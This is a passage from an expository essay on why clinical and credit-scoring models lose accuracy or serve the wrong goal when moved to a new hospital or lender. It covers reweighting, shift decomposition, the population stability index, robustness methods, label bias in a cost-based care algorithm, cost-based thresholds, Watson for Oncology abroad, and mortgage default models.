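Reweighting also fails when the receiving institution has cases of a kind that are absent from the source's data. A hospital can't use data from a source that treats only adults to estimate a model's accuracy on children, since pₛ(x) is zero for children and no weight can correct for that. Reweighting is also unreliable when the source has only a few such cases. If only 10 of the source's 1,000 patients were older and each needed a weight of 60, the estimate for most of the receiving hospital's patients would depend on those 10 people.

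Reweighting can also fail when hospitals measure patients differently. Butler and colleagues describe an invented case in which researchers reweight a sepsis model's data for a second hospital and see little improvement. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings at each. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

A more general version of the identity allows every kind of shift. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, use the ratio of the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes:

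w(x, y) = pᵣ(x, y) / pₛ(x, y) = [pᵣ(y | x) / pₛ(y | x)] × [pᵣ(x) / pₛ(x)]

The right-hand factor corrects for covariate shift and the left-hand one for concept shift. But calculating the left-hand factor requires knowing how outcomes relate to inputs at the receiving institution, which is usually what the institution is trying to find out.

### Splitting a fall in accuracy into parts

Once the receiving hospital has outcomes, it can divide the 14-point fall in the example by cause. Applying the source hospital's accuracy in each age group to the receiving hospital's age mix gives 83%. The 8-point fall from 91% to 83% is due to case mix, and the remaining 6-point fall to 77% is due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

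The split depends on the order of the steps, however. If the hospital changes the accuracy of each group first and keeps the source's age mix, overall accuracy falls from 91% to 89%, so the changed relation accounts for 2 points and the change in age mix for the other 12. If it changes the age mix first, the changed relation accounts for 6 points. Both calculations are correct. They differ because older patients, the group whose accuracy fell, make up 20% of the source's patients and 60% of the hospital's.

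Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two sites on a shared mix, made up mainly of the kinds of case that are common at both. They set each kind's share in proportion to

pₛ(x) pᵣ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pᵣ(x))

In the example, this gives a mix of 64% younger and 36% older patients. The fall then has three parts:

| Step | Accuracy | Fall |
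|---|---|---|
| Source's patients, source's relation | 91.0% | |
| Shared mix, source's relation | 87.8% | 3.2 points, case mix |
| Shared mix, receiving hospital's relation | 84.2% | 3.6 points, changed relation |
| Receiving hospital's patients and relation | 77.0% | 7.2 points, case mix |

A shared mix is a convention, and Cai and colleagues note that others are possible. It is practical because, with dozens of inputs, many combinations occur at only one of the two sites, and nobody can compare the sites on cases that one of them doesn't have.

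Dozens of inputs have too many combinations to count the share of cases in each, so the researchers estimate the weights with a second model. They pool the cases from both sites and train a classifier to predict each case's site from its inputs. If the pool has equally many cases from each site, each source case gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the receiving site, and each receiving case gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the source. Cases that the classifier confidently assigns to their own site therefore get little weight. The two middle rows of the table are the weighted average losses at the two sites.

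The likely remedy differs for each part of the loss. If accuracy falls between the source's mix of cases and the shared mix, the receiving site has more of the cases on which the model already did poorly, and reweighting the training data may help. If it falls between the shared mix and the receiving site's own mix, the model does poorly on cases that were rare in its training data, and the developer needs more of them. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the developer needs to add new inputs or train the model on local outcomes.

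Cai and colleagues tested this method on US census data. Their model, which predicted whether people had a job, was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Using the method, they attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. They had deliberately left out education, which is higher in Maryland. When they added it and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

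In another test, the researchers trained a model on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the loss of accuracy mainly to case mix, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. These tests show that the method finds causes that researchers have planted. A hospital wouldn't know in advance that an input like education was missing, and the method would show only that the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed.

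Fixing one cause may also leave most of the loss. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies a related method to a model that predicts death in intensive care and was moved from the Midwest to the South of the United States. The researchers had altered the age mix of the Midwestern patients to make the shift larger. Correcting the age mix and retraining the model reduced the drop in performance by 37%.

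### The population stability index

Banks often monitor a scorecard with the population stability index, which compares the distribution of scores now with the distribution when the developer built the model. The bank divides the scores into bands. If s is the share of the source's cases in a band and r is the share of the receiving bank's cases, then

index = Σ (r − s) × ln (r / s)

Each term is positive or zero, because r − s and ln (r / s) always have the same sign. Here is a calculation with three bands:

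| Risk band | Source, s | Receiving, r | r − s | ln (r / s) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This bank's index is well below 0.1, so it would conclude that its population is stable, even though its high-risk band is 50% larger than the source's. If 2%, 6% and 20% of accounts in the three bands go bad at both banks, the overall share of bad accounts is 6.8% at the source and 8.6% at the receiving bank, which is about a quarter higher.

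The index can also be zero when the scorecard fails completely. Suppose the receiving bank has the same shares of accounts in the three bands as the source: 50%, 30% and 20%. At the source, the bands' bad rates are 2%, 6% and 20%, which gives the scorecard an AUROC of 0.76. At the receiving bank, 6.8% of accounts go bad in every band, so the AUROC is 0.5. The index is still zero because its formula doesn't include outcomes.

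A high index doesn't prove that the scorecard has failed either. A lender with riskier applicants should see more of them in the high-risk band, and the scorecard may still rank them well. A high index is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

Including outcomes makes this kind of comparison more informative. Bertsimas and colleagues studied six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan that operate on bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. For each pair of hospitals, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of data, using inputs and outcomes together. The population stability index is the sum of two such divergences, one in each direction, for the scores alone. When the divergence between two hospitals was larger, a model trained at one tended to be worse calibrated at the other. The rank correlation was 0.61 for patients who had surgery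 alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

The difference in average outcome between the two hospitals, a much cruder measure, predicted calibration about as well, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74. A hospital choosing between published models could therefore start by comparing its own recurrence rate with the rates in the groups the models came from. However, this evidence covers only six hospitals treating one condition, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

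### Matching patients to the source population

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the outcomes of that hospital's patients may be harder to predict, or the model may be less accurate even for similar patients. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate these explanations using data from 10,693 people who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They trained a model to predict death within 30 days on data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each hospital in turn. Then they reweighted the left-out hospital's patients to resemble those in the training data and tested the model again.

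Error was higher at four of the five hospitals than in the internal test. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of them, so differences between patients seem to explain most of it there. The gap remained at Hospital 5.

Hospital 5 may differ in something other than the recorded inputs. Its doctors reached the heart through the groin in only 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. Matching should account for the route, but a hospital that so often chooses another route may also select or treat its patients differently in ways the registry doesn't record. Chance is another possible explanation, because a death rate of 2.7% among 1,672 patients means only about 45 deaths. None of the five hospitals reached the 100 deaths that the usual rule of thumb requires for a validation.

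The researchers also scored how unfamiliar each patient was. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it, on patients from the training hospitals. It reconstructs unusual records less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. At all five hospitals, predictions were worse for unfamiliar patients. At Hospital 4, error rose slowly with unfamiliarity and then jumped in the most unfamiliar tenth of patients.

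A developer could reasonably conclude from the matched results that the model is sound, but the receiving hospital has less reason for reassurance because it must also treat the unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest adapting the model if these patients are numerous and withholding its predictions for them if they are few.

### Testing for practice shift

Pike's study measured how much a model gains from knowing when and how often staff take measurements, and whether the gain survives a move. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. They learned from 7,762 patients at the Boston hospital. Pike then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals in the eICU database, a collection of US intensive-care records. The inputs came in three sets, each of which added to the one before, with these AUROCs:

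| Inputs | Same hospital, later | 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest readings | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends in the readings | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the readings helped the model both in Boston and elsewhere. The timing and frequency of measurements helped in Boston but brought no clear benefit elsewhere, which fits the idea that the model had learned one hospital's routine. Timing inputs also made the model more sensitive to losing recent measurements. Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements and, for comparison, the same number at random. The extra loss of accuracy from deleting the last 12 hours was over four times as large for the model with timing inputs as for the one without them.

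The rest of Pike's results suggest that developers should not exclude all data that reflects staff behaviour. A model trained on the eICU hospitals benefited from timing and frequency, both at other eICU hospitals and in Boston. It still did so when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals probably mattered more than the number of patients.

Jeanselme and colleagues argue that ignoring the measurement process makes a model less portable. They trained models on patients admitted to the Boston hospital on weekdays and tested them on weekend patients, whose laboratory tests follow a different pattern. A network that predicted the timing and choice of tests alongside survival did better than models that ignored the testing pattern. But weekdays and weekends at one hospital share equipment, rules and many staff, so the change is much smaller than in a move to 204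 hospitals.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, take the opposite approach and try to remove local practice from what the model learns. Their network turns each patient's record into a list of numbers. A second network tries to guess the hospital from these numbers, and training rewards the first network for making it fail. A further penalty applies if the best way to predict outcomes from the numbers differs between hospitals. The researchers trained on three hospital systems and tested on a fourth:

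| | Ordinary training | Practice-invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the training hospitals | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| AUROC at the new hospital | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Accuracy of guessing the hospital | 72% | 40% |

The new method recovered about half of the drop in AUROC and also improved calibration. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single unnamed held-out hospital and is reported without confidence intervals. The method also assumes that practice affects what the records contain but has no direct effect on the outcome. This may not hold, because hospitals also differ in how they treat patients, and treatment affects who survives.

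### Training methods meant to survive a move

Computer scientists have proposed many general methods for training a model to work at places that supplied none of its training data. The usual baseline is to pool the data from all the training hospitals and minimise the average loss. One alternative, GroupDRO, gives more weight to whichever training hospital has the highest loss. Another, VREx, penalises differences in loss between hospitals.

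*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared pooled training with seven domain generalization methods on chest X-rays and on eICU intensive-care records divided by region. None of the methods was consistently better than pooled training on the X-rays. On the intensive-care records, they did slightly better only when the researchers added a strong artificial shortcut to the data.

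The eICU results may reflect an easy test. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary models already did well across the eICU regions, which left little room for improvement. The database covers 208 hospitals, so the training data probably include a hospital similar to almost any test hospital.

Their own, harder comparison used 334,812 intensive-care stays from eICU, the Boston hospital, Amsterdam and a Swiss hospital. The largest drop in AUROC when a model moved was 0.21, for a kidney-injury model trained in Amsterdam and tested on eICU. Models trained on pooled data from three of the sources generally did about as well at the fourth as the best single-source model, but they often overestimated risk. None of five robustness methods consistently beat pooled training. VREx, for example, raised the AUROC for kidney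 injury from 0.68 to 0.75 at the Swiss hospital but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.66 at eICU. A developer who doesn't know where a model will be deployed can't tell which of these effects to expect.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also show why an unchanged AUROC can mislead. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston scored 0.824 on the same Boston data. The Boston patients were easier to rank, which hid how far the eICU model fell short of a local one.

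Other researchers have reported gains on eICU. In *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), ordinary training averaged an AUROC of 0.852 in a region left out of training, while seven robustness methods averaged 0.868 to 0.914. That study used only about 8,000 patients. Many of these methods also make a network less likely to fit accidental patterns, which matters more when data are scarce, so a large pooled dataset might have brought the same benefit. The highest score came from the method the paper proposes. Similarly, *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) found minimal gains on eICU from two standard methods and larger gains from the method it proposes.

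Pooled averages can also make a method look better than it is, because an overestimate at one hospital cancels an underestimate at another. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a method that accounts for missing measurements. It compares results hospital by hospital across 76 eICU hospitals and finds that none of the improvements is distinguishable from zero after correcting for the number of comparisons.

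Cai and colleagues offer one explanation for these disappointing results. Using satellite images, they tested a method that, like Zhang and Li's, hides from the model which site a case came from. The method reduced the loss due to changed inputs, as intended, but the loss due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes grew, and overall the method did no better than ordinary training. Forcing two sites to look alike can merge cases that have different outcomes.

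The best large-scale evidence for a robustness method comes from Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. Anchor regression minimises

Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) × Σ n × (average error in the database)²

where the left-hand sum runs over patients, the right-hand one over databases, and n is the number of cases in a database. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model that is too high on average at one hospital and too low at another, even if the errors cancel overall. The idea is to favour stable relations. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but the link between these drugs and death depends on how sick a patient must be before a particular hospital prescribes them.

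The method helped most at the sites least like the training data, such as a Chinese children's hospital. This is consistent with the eICU results, where the sites were similar and the method had little room to help.

Londschien and colleagues also asked when outside data stop being useful. With very few local cases, a hospital should use the external model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model on local data. With enough local data, the external records add nothing, and the hospital should train its own model. In earlier work on similar data, Burger and colleagues found that quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

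### What an institution can learn before it has outcomes

Inputs alone can expose wrong units, empty fields and patients unlike any in the training data. They show how many people the model would flag. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, they can also be used with the reweighting identity to estimate accuracy.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends this estimate to sources that recorded outcomes for only some people, as lenders do. Each source case with a known outcome gets a second weight, equal to one divided by the probability that someone with those inputs has a recorded outcome. If doctors test a quarter of patients of a certain kind, each tested patient counts four times. The final method also predicts the loss for each kind of case, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the weights.

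They tested their method on eICU hospitals with real patients and simulated outcomes, so they knew the right answer. At three hospitals whose patients differed from the source's in age or ethnicity, the method had less bias than methods that corrected only one of the two problems. Using real laboratory results, they estimated that a model of heart strain would have a substantially larger error at two of the hospitals than they would have expected from the source's own figures. Nobody can check this estimate fully, because there are no results for the patients whom doctors didn't test.

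The method assumes that P(Y | X) is the same at both hospitals and that the decision to test depends only on recorded inputs. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the available data can't test either assumption. In a simulation, larger changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes made every method they tried more biased.

The sepsis example from the beginning shows why no cleverer method can avoid this. The model had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and at the second hospital it flagged 114 patients in 1,000. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the hospital can work out its prevalence without diagnosing anybody:

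prevalence = (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 2%

But a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and the model's sensitivity has fallen to 24% would also get 114 alerts per 1,000 patients, 24 of them correct and 90 false. The model would miss 76 patients with sepsis there, compared with 4 at the first hospital, and its inputs could be the same at both. A doctor who reviewed the charts of 100 patients without an alert would expect to find at most one case of sepsis at the first hospital and about nine at the second.

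## When does the model serve another institution's goal?

A borrowed model can rank a hospital's patients well, assign them accurate probabilities and still direct staff to the wrong people. Methods that compare two institutions' data can't detect this problem, because the data may be the same at both.

A model may serve another institution's goal if its outcome label stands for something the receiving institution doesn't want to predict, or if its threshold reflects how another institution weighed false alarms against missed cases. If the model recommends treatments instead of estimating risks, its advice may also reflect the preferences of the doctors who helped build it.

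### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients for care management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

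The algorithm's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more chronic conditions, higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate forecast of costs understated how ill they were. Obermeyer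 and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including practical barriers to reaching care, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

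They then trained three new models on the hospital's own patients, changing only the label. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
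| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first row helps separate the two causes of failure. The model retrained on local costs selected a group that was only 14.1% Black, and changing the label nearly doubled that share. If the main problem had been that this hospital's patients differed from those in the commercial algorithm's nationwide training data, retraining on local costs should have helped.

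Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Cost is a reasonable label for some purposes. An insurer setting next year's budget needs a forecast of costs, and the programme was partly meant to save money. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

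Epic's first sepsis model, trained on the sepsis that clinicians recognised and billed for, may have had a milder version of this problem.

### Why two hospitals need different thresholds

Even with the right label, a hospital has to decide how high a risk justifies an alert. Let p be the probability that a patient has the outcome, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented. If staff act, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If they don't, it is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

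(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN)

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The alert threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm at Hospital A and 4 times as bad at Hospital B. Hospital A's threshold is then 1/20, or 0.05, and Hospital B's is 1/5, or 0.20. A patient with a risk of 0.10 should trigger an alert at Hospital A but not at Hospital B, even if the hospitals agree about the risk. False alarms might do more harm at Hospital B because it has fewer nurses, so each one takes a nurse away from someone who is seriously ill.

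Net benefit measures how much a model is worth at a given ratio of costs. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, recommend it over purely statistical measures. With t as the threshold and n as the number of patients,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. It is 1/19 for Hospital A, so the formula subtracts one correct alert for every 19 false alarms there. It is 1/4 for Hospital B, so the formula subtracts one for every four.

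Imagine that both hospitals use the same perfectly calibrated model and have the same mix of patients. Out of every 1,000, 600 have a risk of 3%, 300 have a risk of 10% and 100 have a risk of 40%, so 88 have the outcome. A threshold of 0.05 gives 70 correct alerts and 330 false ones. A threshold of 0.20 gives 40 correct alerts and 60 false ones. The net benefit per 1,000 patients is:

| Policy | Hospital A (a miss costs 19 false alarms) | Hospital B (a miss costs 4 false alarms) |
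|---|---|---|
| Alert at 0.05 or above | 52.6 | −12.5 |
| Alert at 0.20 or above | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| Alert for everyone | 40.0 | −140.0 |
| Alert for nobody | 0 | 0 |

If either hospital used the other's threshold, it would do better without the model, Hospital A by checking every patient and Hospital B by having no alerts. The model's AUROC and calibration are the same at both hospitals, so checking them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

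How much worse a miss is than a false alarm can also determine which model a hospital should buy. Assel and colleagues compared two tests for a condition with a prevalence of 20%. One had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other had those figures reversed. Both had an AUROC of 0.725. When a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 169 for the more sensitive test and 98 for the more specific one. When a miss is 4 times as bad, they tie at 90, and at lower ratios the more specific test is better. A hospital that buys a test because it worked well elsewhere could therefore make the wrong choice even if its patients are identical to the ones there.

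### The same rule for loans

For a lender, a false alarm means refusing someone who would have repaid, which costs the profit on that loan. A miss means lending to someone who defaults. If p is the probability of default, lending pays when

(1 − p) × margin > p × loss

p < margin / (margin + loss)

A lender that earns $10 on every $100 it lends and loses $40 when a borrower defaults can accept a default risk of up to 10/50, or 20%. A lender that earns $3 and loses $57 can accept only 3/60, or 5%. On a $100 loan to an applicant with a 10% risk, the first lender earns an expected $5 and the second loses an expected $3. If the second lender copies the first's scorecard and cut-off, it will lose money on many of its loans, even though the scorecard is accurate.

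The study of six US banks used the same costs for all of them, 13.5% of the balance for freezing a good account and 30% for leaving a bad one open. With these costs, a bank should freeze an account when the risk that it is bad exceeds 13.5/43.5, or 31%. For a bank that earned half as much from each good customer, the threshold would be 18%, so it should freeze an account with a 25% risk that the first bank would leave open.

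### Watson's treatment advice outside the United States

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with specialists from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The system drew on US national guidelines and the centre's own cases. It sorted possible treatments for each patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hospitals in several Asian countries tested it.

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. For 53% of patients, the local team of specialists chose a treatment that Watson had recommended. Agreement was 82% in the eight studies for which the researchers could also count treatments that Watson had listed for consideration. It ranged from 58% for stomach cancer to 89% for breast cancer.

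Much of the disagreement came from what local doctors preferred or could offer. Chinese doctors often treated lung cancer with icotinib and Endostar, which Watson did not suggest. In one Chinese study, adding these two drugs to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%. Some drugs that Watson did suggest were not sold in China, and patients often couldn't afford trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug. In South Korea, Watson and local specialists both recommended regorafenib for some patients with advanced rectal cancer, but national insurance didn't cover it, and some patients received older chemotherapy instead.

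Patients differed between countries too. Mutations in the EGFR gene occur in about 15% of lung cancers in Europe and America and more than half of those in China. This statistical shift changes how many patients need a drug aimed at the mutation, but not necessarily which drug is best for a patient whose mutation status the doctor knows. Price and availability, however, can lead doctors to choose different drugs for two patients with identical records.

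Some disagreements had nothing to do with preferences. Watson ruled out a drug combination for one Chinese patient because of a poor kidney result. The local team suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later and gave the treatment.

Agreement varied widely even within one country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese review in which Watson agreed with doctors on 96.9% of lung cancers, compared with 65.8% in the other study. The mix of patients may explain some of the gap, since agreement on lung cancer in the pooled data was 91% for the most advanced stage and 63% for earlier stages.

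A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the advice is good, since local doctors can be wrong. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, an IBM-funded study at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They paired the treatment each patient had received with one that Watson recommended. If the two differed, a panel of the hospital's own cancer specialists judged both without knowing which was which. The researchers included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removed one common reason for disagreement.

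The two treatments were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. Across all 313, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 (24%) and the doctors' choice unacceptable in 47 (15%). Both counts include the 28 pairs in which it rejected both treatments. When it found both acceptable but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times.

The panel defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's own practices, so the 24% measures how often Watson's advice didn't fit this hospital, not how often it was wrong. In one case, the panel considered Watson's chemotherapy too toxic for a 75-year-old. In another, it objected to a drug's bleeding risk and price. But in one case it preferred Watson's choice because it was cheaper. Another hospital could reasonably weigh age, side effects and money differently.

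### Ranking borrowers and forecasting losses

Banks use credit scores for several purposes, and a model built for one may be poor at another. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, warned in workshop slides that a model chosen for how well it separates high-risk from low-risk borrowers may be poor at predicting how many will default (OCC, 2006).

The slides illustrate this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a common measure of scorecards. It is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who fall below that score. In the OCC's example, 56.8% of defaulters and 30.4% of other borrowers scored below 40, which gives a statistic of about 26.5. Like AUROC, the statistic depends only on how borrowers are ranked.

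Suppose a bank lends $100 million in equal loans and loses half of each loan that defaults. Its model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, but 4% do, so the bank loses $2 million instead of the $1 million it expected. If it uses the model only to refuse the riskiest tenth of applicants, the error makes no difference, because the same people are in that tenth. If it uses the model to set interest rates or decide how much money to hold in reserve, it will be $1 million short.

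Recalibration on recent local defaults can fix this as long as the relation between the score and default stays the same, but lenders themselves can change it.

### When incentives change the data

Securitisation means pooling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that its growth made US mortgage lenders less careful about information that investors couldn't see. An investor can check a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A loan officer's suspicion that the borrower may soon lose a job is much harder to verify, so it doesn't affect the price that investors pay. A lender therefore has much less reason to investigate such things if it sells its loans than if it keeps them.

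Lender A's staff asked people with a missed payment about their savings. If the lender started selling its loans and its staff stopped asking, 21% of these borrowers' loans would go bad instead of 5%. This would undermine a model because the inputs in the borrowers' records would look the same as before.

Rajan and colleagues tested the idea on subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weaker credit. Lenders securitised about 35% of these loans on average in 1997–2000 and about 70% from 2001. In the study's 2009 working version, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. This fits the claim that lenders came to rely on little besides these two measures.

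The researchers then trained a model to predict defaults on loans from 1997–2000 and applied it to later ones. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, more than twice the 6.1% that the model predicted. For 2006 loans, the average gap between the actual and predicted default rates was 25.5 percentage points. The gaps were larger for borrowers with low credit scores, small deposits and little documentation, for whom a loan officer's private knowledge should matter most.

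Falling house prices explain some of the later defaults, but the model also predicted too few defaults on loans issued in 2001–2004, while prices were rising. When the researchers allowed for house prices and retrained the model on more recent loans, about half of the error remained.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation is the main explanation. They studied mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016. Securitisation by private firms without government backing, the kind Rajan and colleagues examined, had nearly disappeared after 2008, yet default models still performed poorly on later loans. They point to changes in the economy that alter how a borrower's characteristics relate to later events that trigger default. Their evidence shows that default models can fail without a securitisation boom, but the boom may still have made them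 worse in the early 2000s, as the pattern across borrowers suggests.

If Rajan and colleagues are right, this case involves both causes of failure. The model had the right label for an investor who wanted to forecast defaults, but the conflict between the lender's and the investor's goals changed the relation between inputs and defaults, which is a concept shift. Retraining the model on every year up to 2005 reduced the gap for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 points. Investors could also address the incentive by requiring lenders to keep more of the loans they make. In the researchers' theoretical model, lenders collect the extra information when they expect to keep the loan.

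### How to tell the causes apart

An institution with records of its own outcomes can look for both causes in four steps:

1. Score past local cases and compare the results with the developer's label. Poor ranking or calibration suggests a statistical shift, although a difference in how the two institutions record the label can look the same.
2. Compare the same scores with the outcome that the institution itself wants to predict. If the model does well against the developer's label and badly against this one, the label is the problem.
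3. Recalibrate the model to the local frequency of the chosen outcome.
4. Calculate net benefit at the institution's own costs, using the vendor's threshold and then the institution's own. Compare both with acting on everyone and acting on nobody. If the model is valuable only at the institution's own threshold, the vendor's reflects different costs.

The hospital's cost algorithm passes the first step because its scores matched later spending, but it fails the second because they didn't match illness equally well for Black and White patients. Michigan's 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model skipped the first step, so its AUROC of 0.63 reflects both different patients and a stricter label. Scoring the same hospitalisations against Epic's label too would have helped separate the two effects.

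Without recalibration, a statistical problem can look like a difference in how two hospitals weigh misses against false alarms. Assel and colleagues took a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.75 and shifted its probabilities downwards. With a miss counted as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, net benefit per 1,000 patients fell from 160 to 148, below the 158 that a hospital would get by treating everyone. A larger shift reduced it to 92. Neither shift changed how the model ranked patients, so recalibration would restore the full net benefit. A hospital that skipped this step might wrongly conclude that the model was useless given how it weighs the two errors.

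If staff disagree about how bad a miss is, they can calculate net benefit across a range of thresholds and see whether the decision changes. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30, which means treating a missed cancer as anywhere from 19 to about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

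The institution's own label can be flawed too. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so it may understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor. Lenders also have the problem of selective labels, since they observe repayment only on the loans they approved.

A system like Watson gives no probabilities, so a hospital can't recalibrate it or change its threshold. But the hospital can use a panel like the one in Bangkok and record why the panel rejects each option. If the reasons are mostly prices and unavailable drugs rather than medical mistakes, the system reflects another hospital's circumstances. Suwanvecho and colleagues did not collect reasons systematically, so their study can't show how common each one was.

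### Is goal mismatch only concept shift?

A statistician could object that goal mismatch doesn't need its own category. If the developer predicts Y and the hospital wants to predict Z, then P(Z | X) differs from P(Y | X), which could be called concept shift. Training the model on local cases labeled with Z would deal with both problems.

The objection is partly right about labels. Once a hospital has chosen the outcome it wants, it can use the same statistical tools to measure how far the model falls short. But concept shift compares the same outcome at two institutions, while a wrong label can cause trouble at just one. If the hospital in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had built the cost model from its own patients' data, it would still have overlooked many of the sickest. More local data would have made the model better at predicting costs.

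The objection fails for thresholds. Hospitals A and B needed different thresholds even though they had the same patients, outcomes and probabilities, and therefore no shift between them. A hospital cannot determine from patient data how many false alarms it should accept to avoid one miss.

Some differences between hospitals are hard to classify as differences in measurement or in goals. If two hospitals define sepsis differently because they record the same illness differently, better measurement could make their definitions agree. But if one wants better Medicare scores and the other wants to find patients who need treatment, converting the records won't settle which definition to use.

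## Did documentation reveal the failures?

A hospital or bank can read the developer's documentation before it tests a borrowed model. Researchers found the failures described so far by testing the models, not by reading their documentation. But a careful reader could have suspected some of the problems from a good description of the model, particularly those caused by the outcome label.

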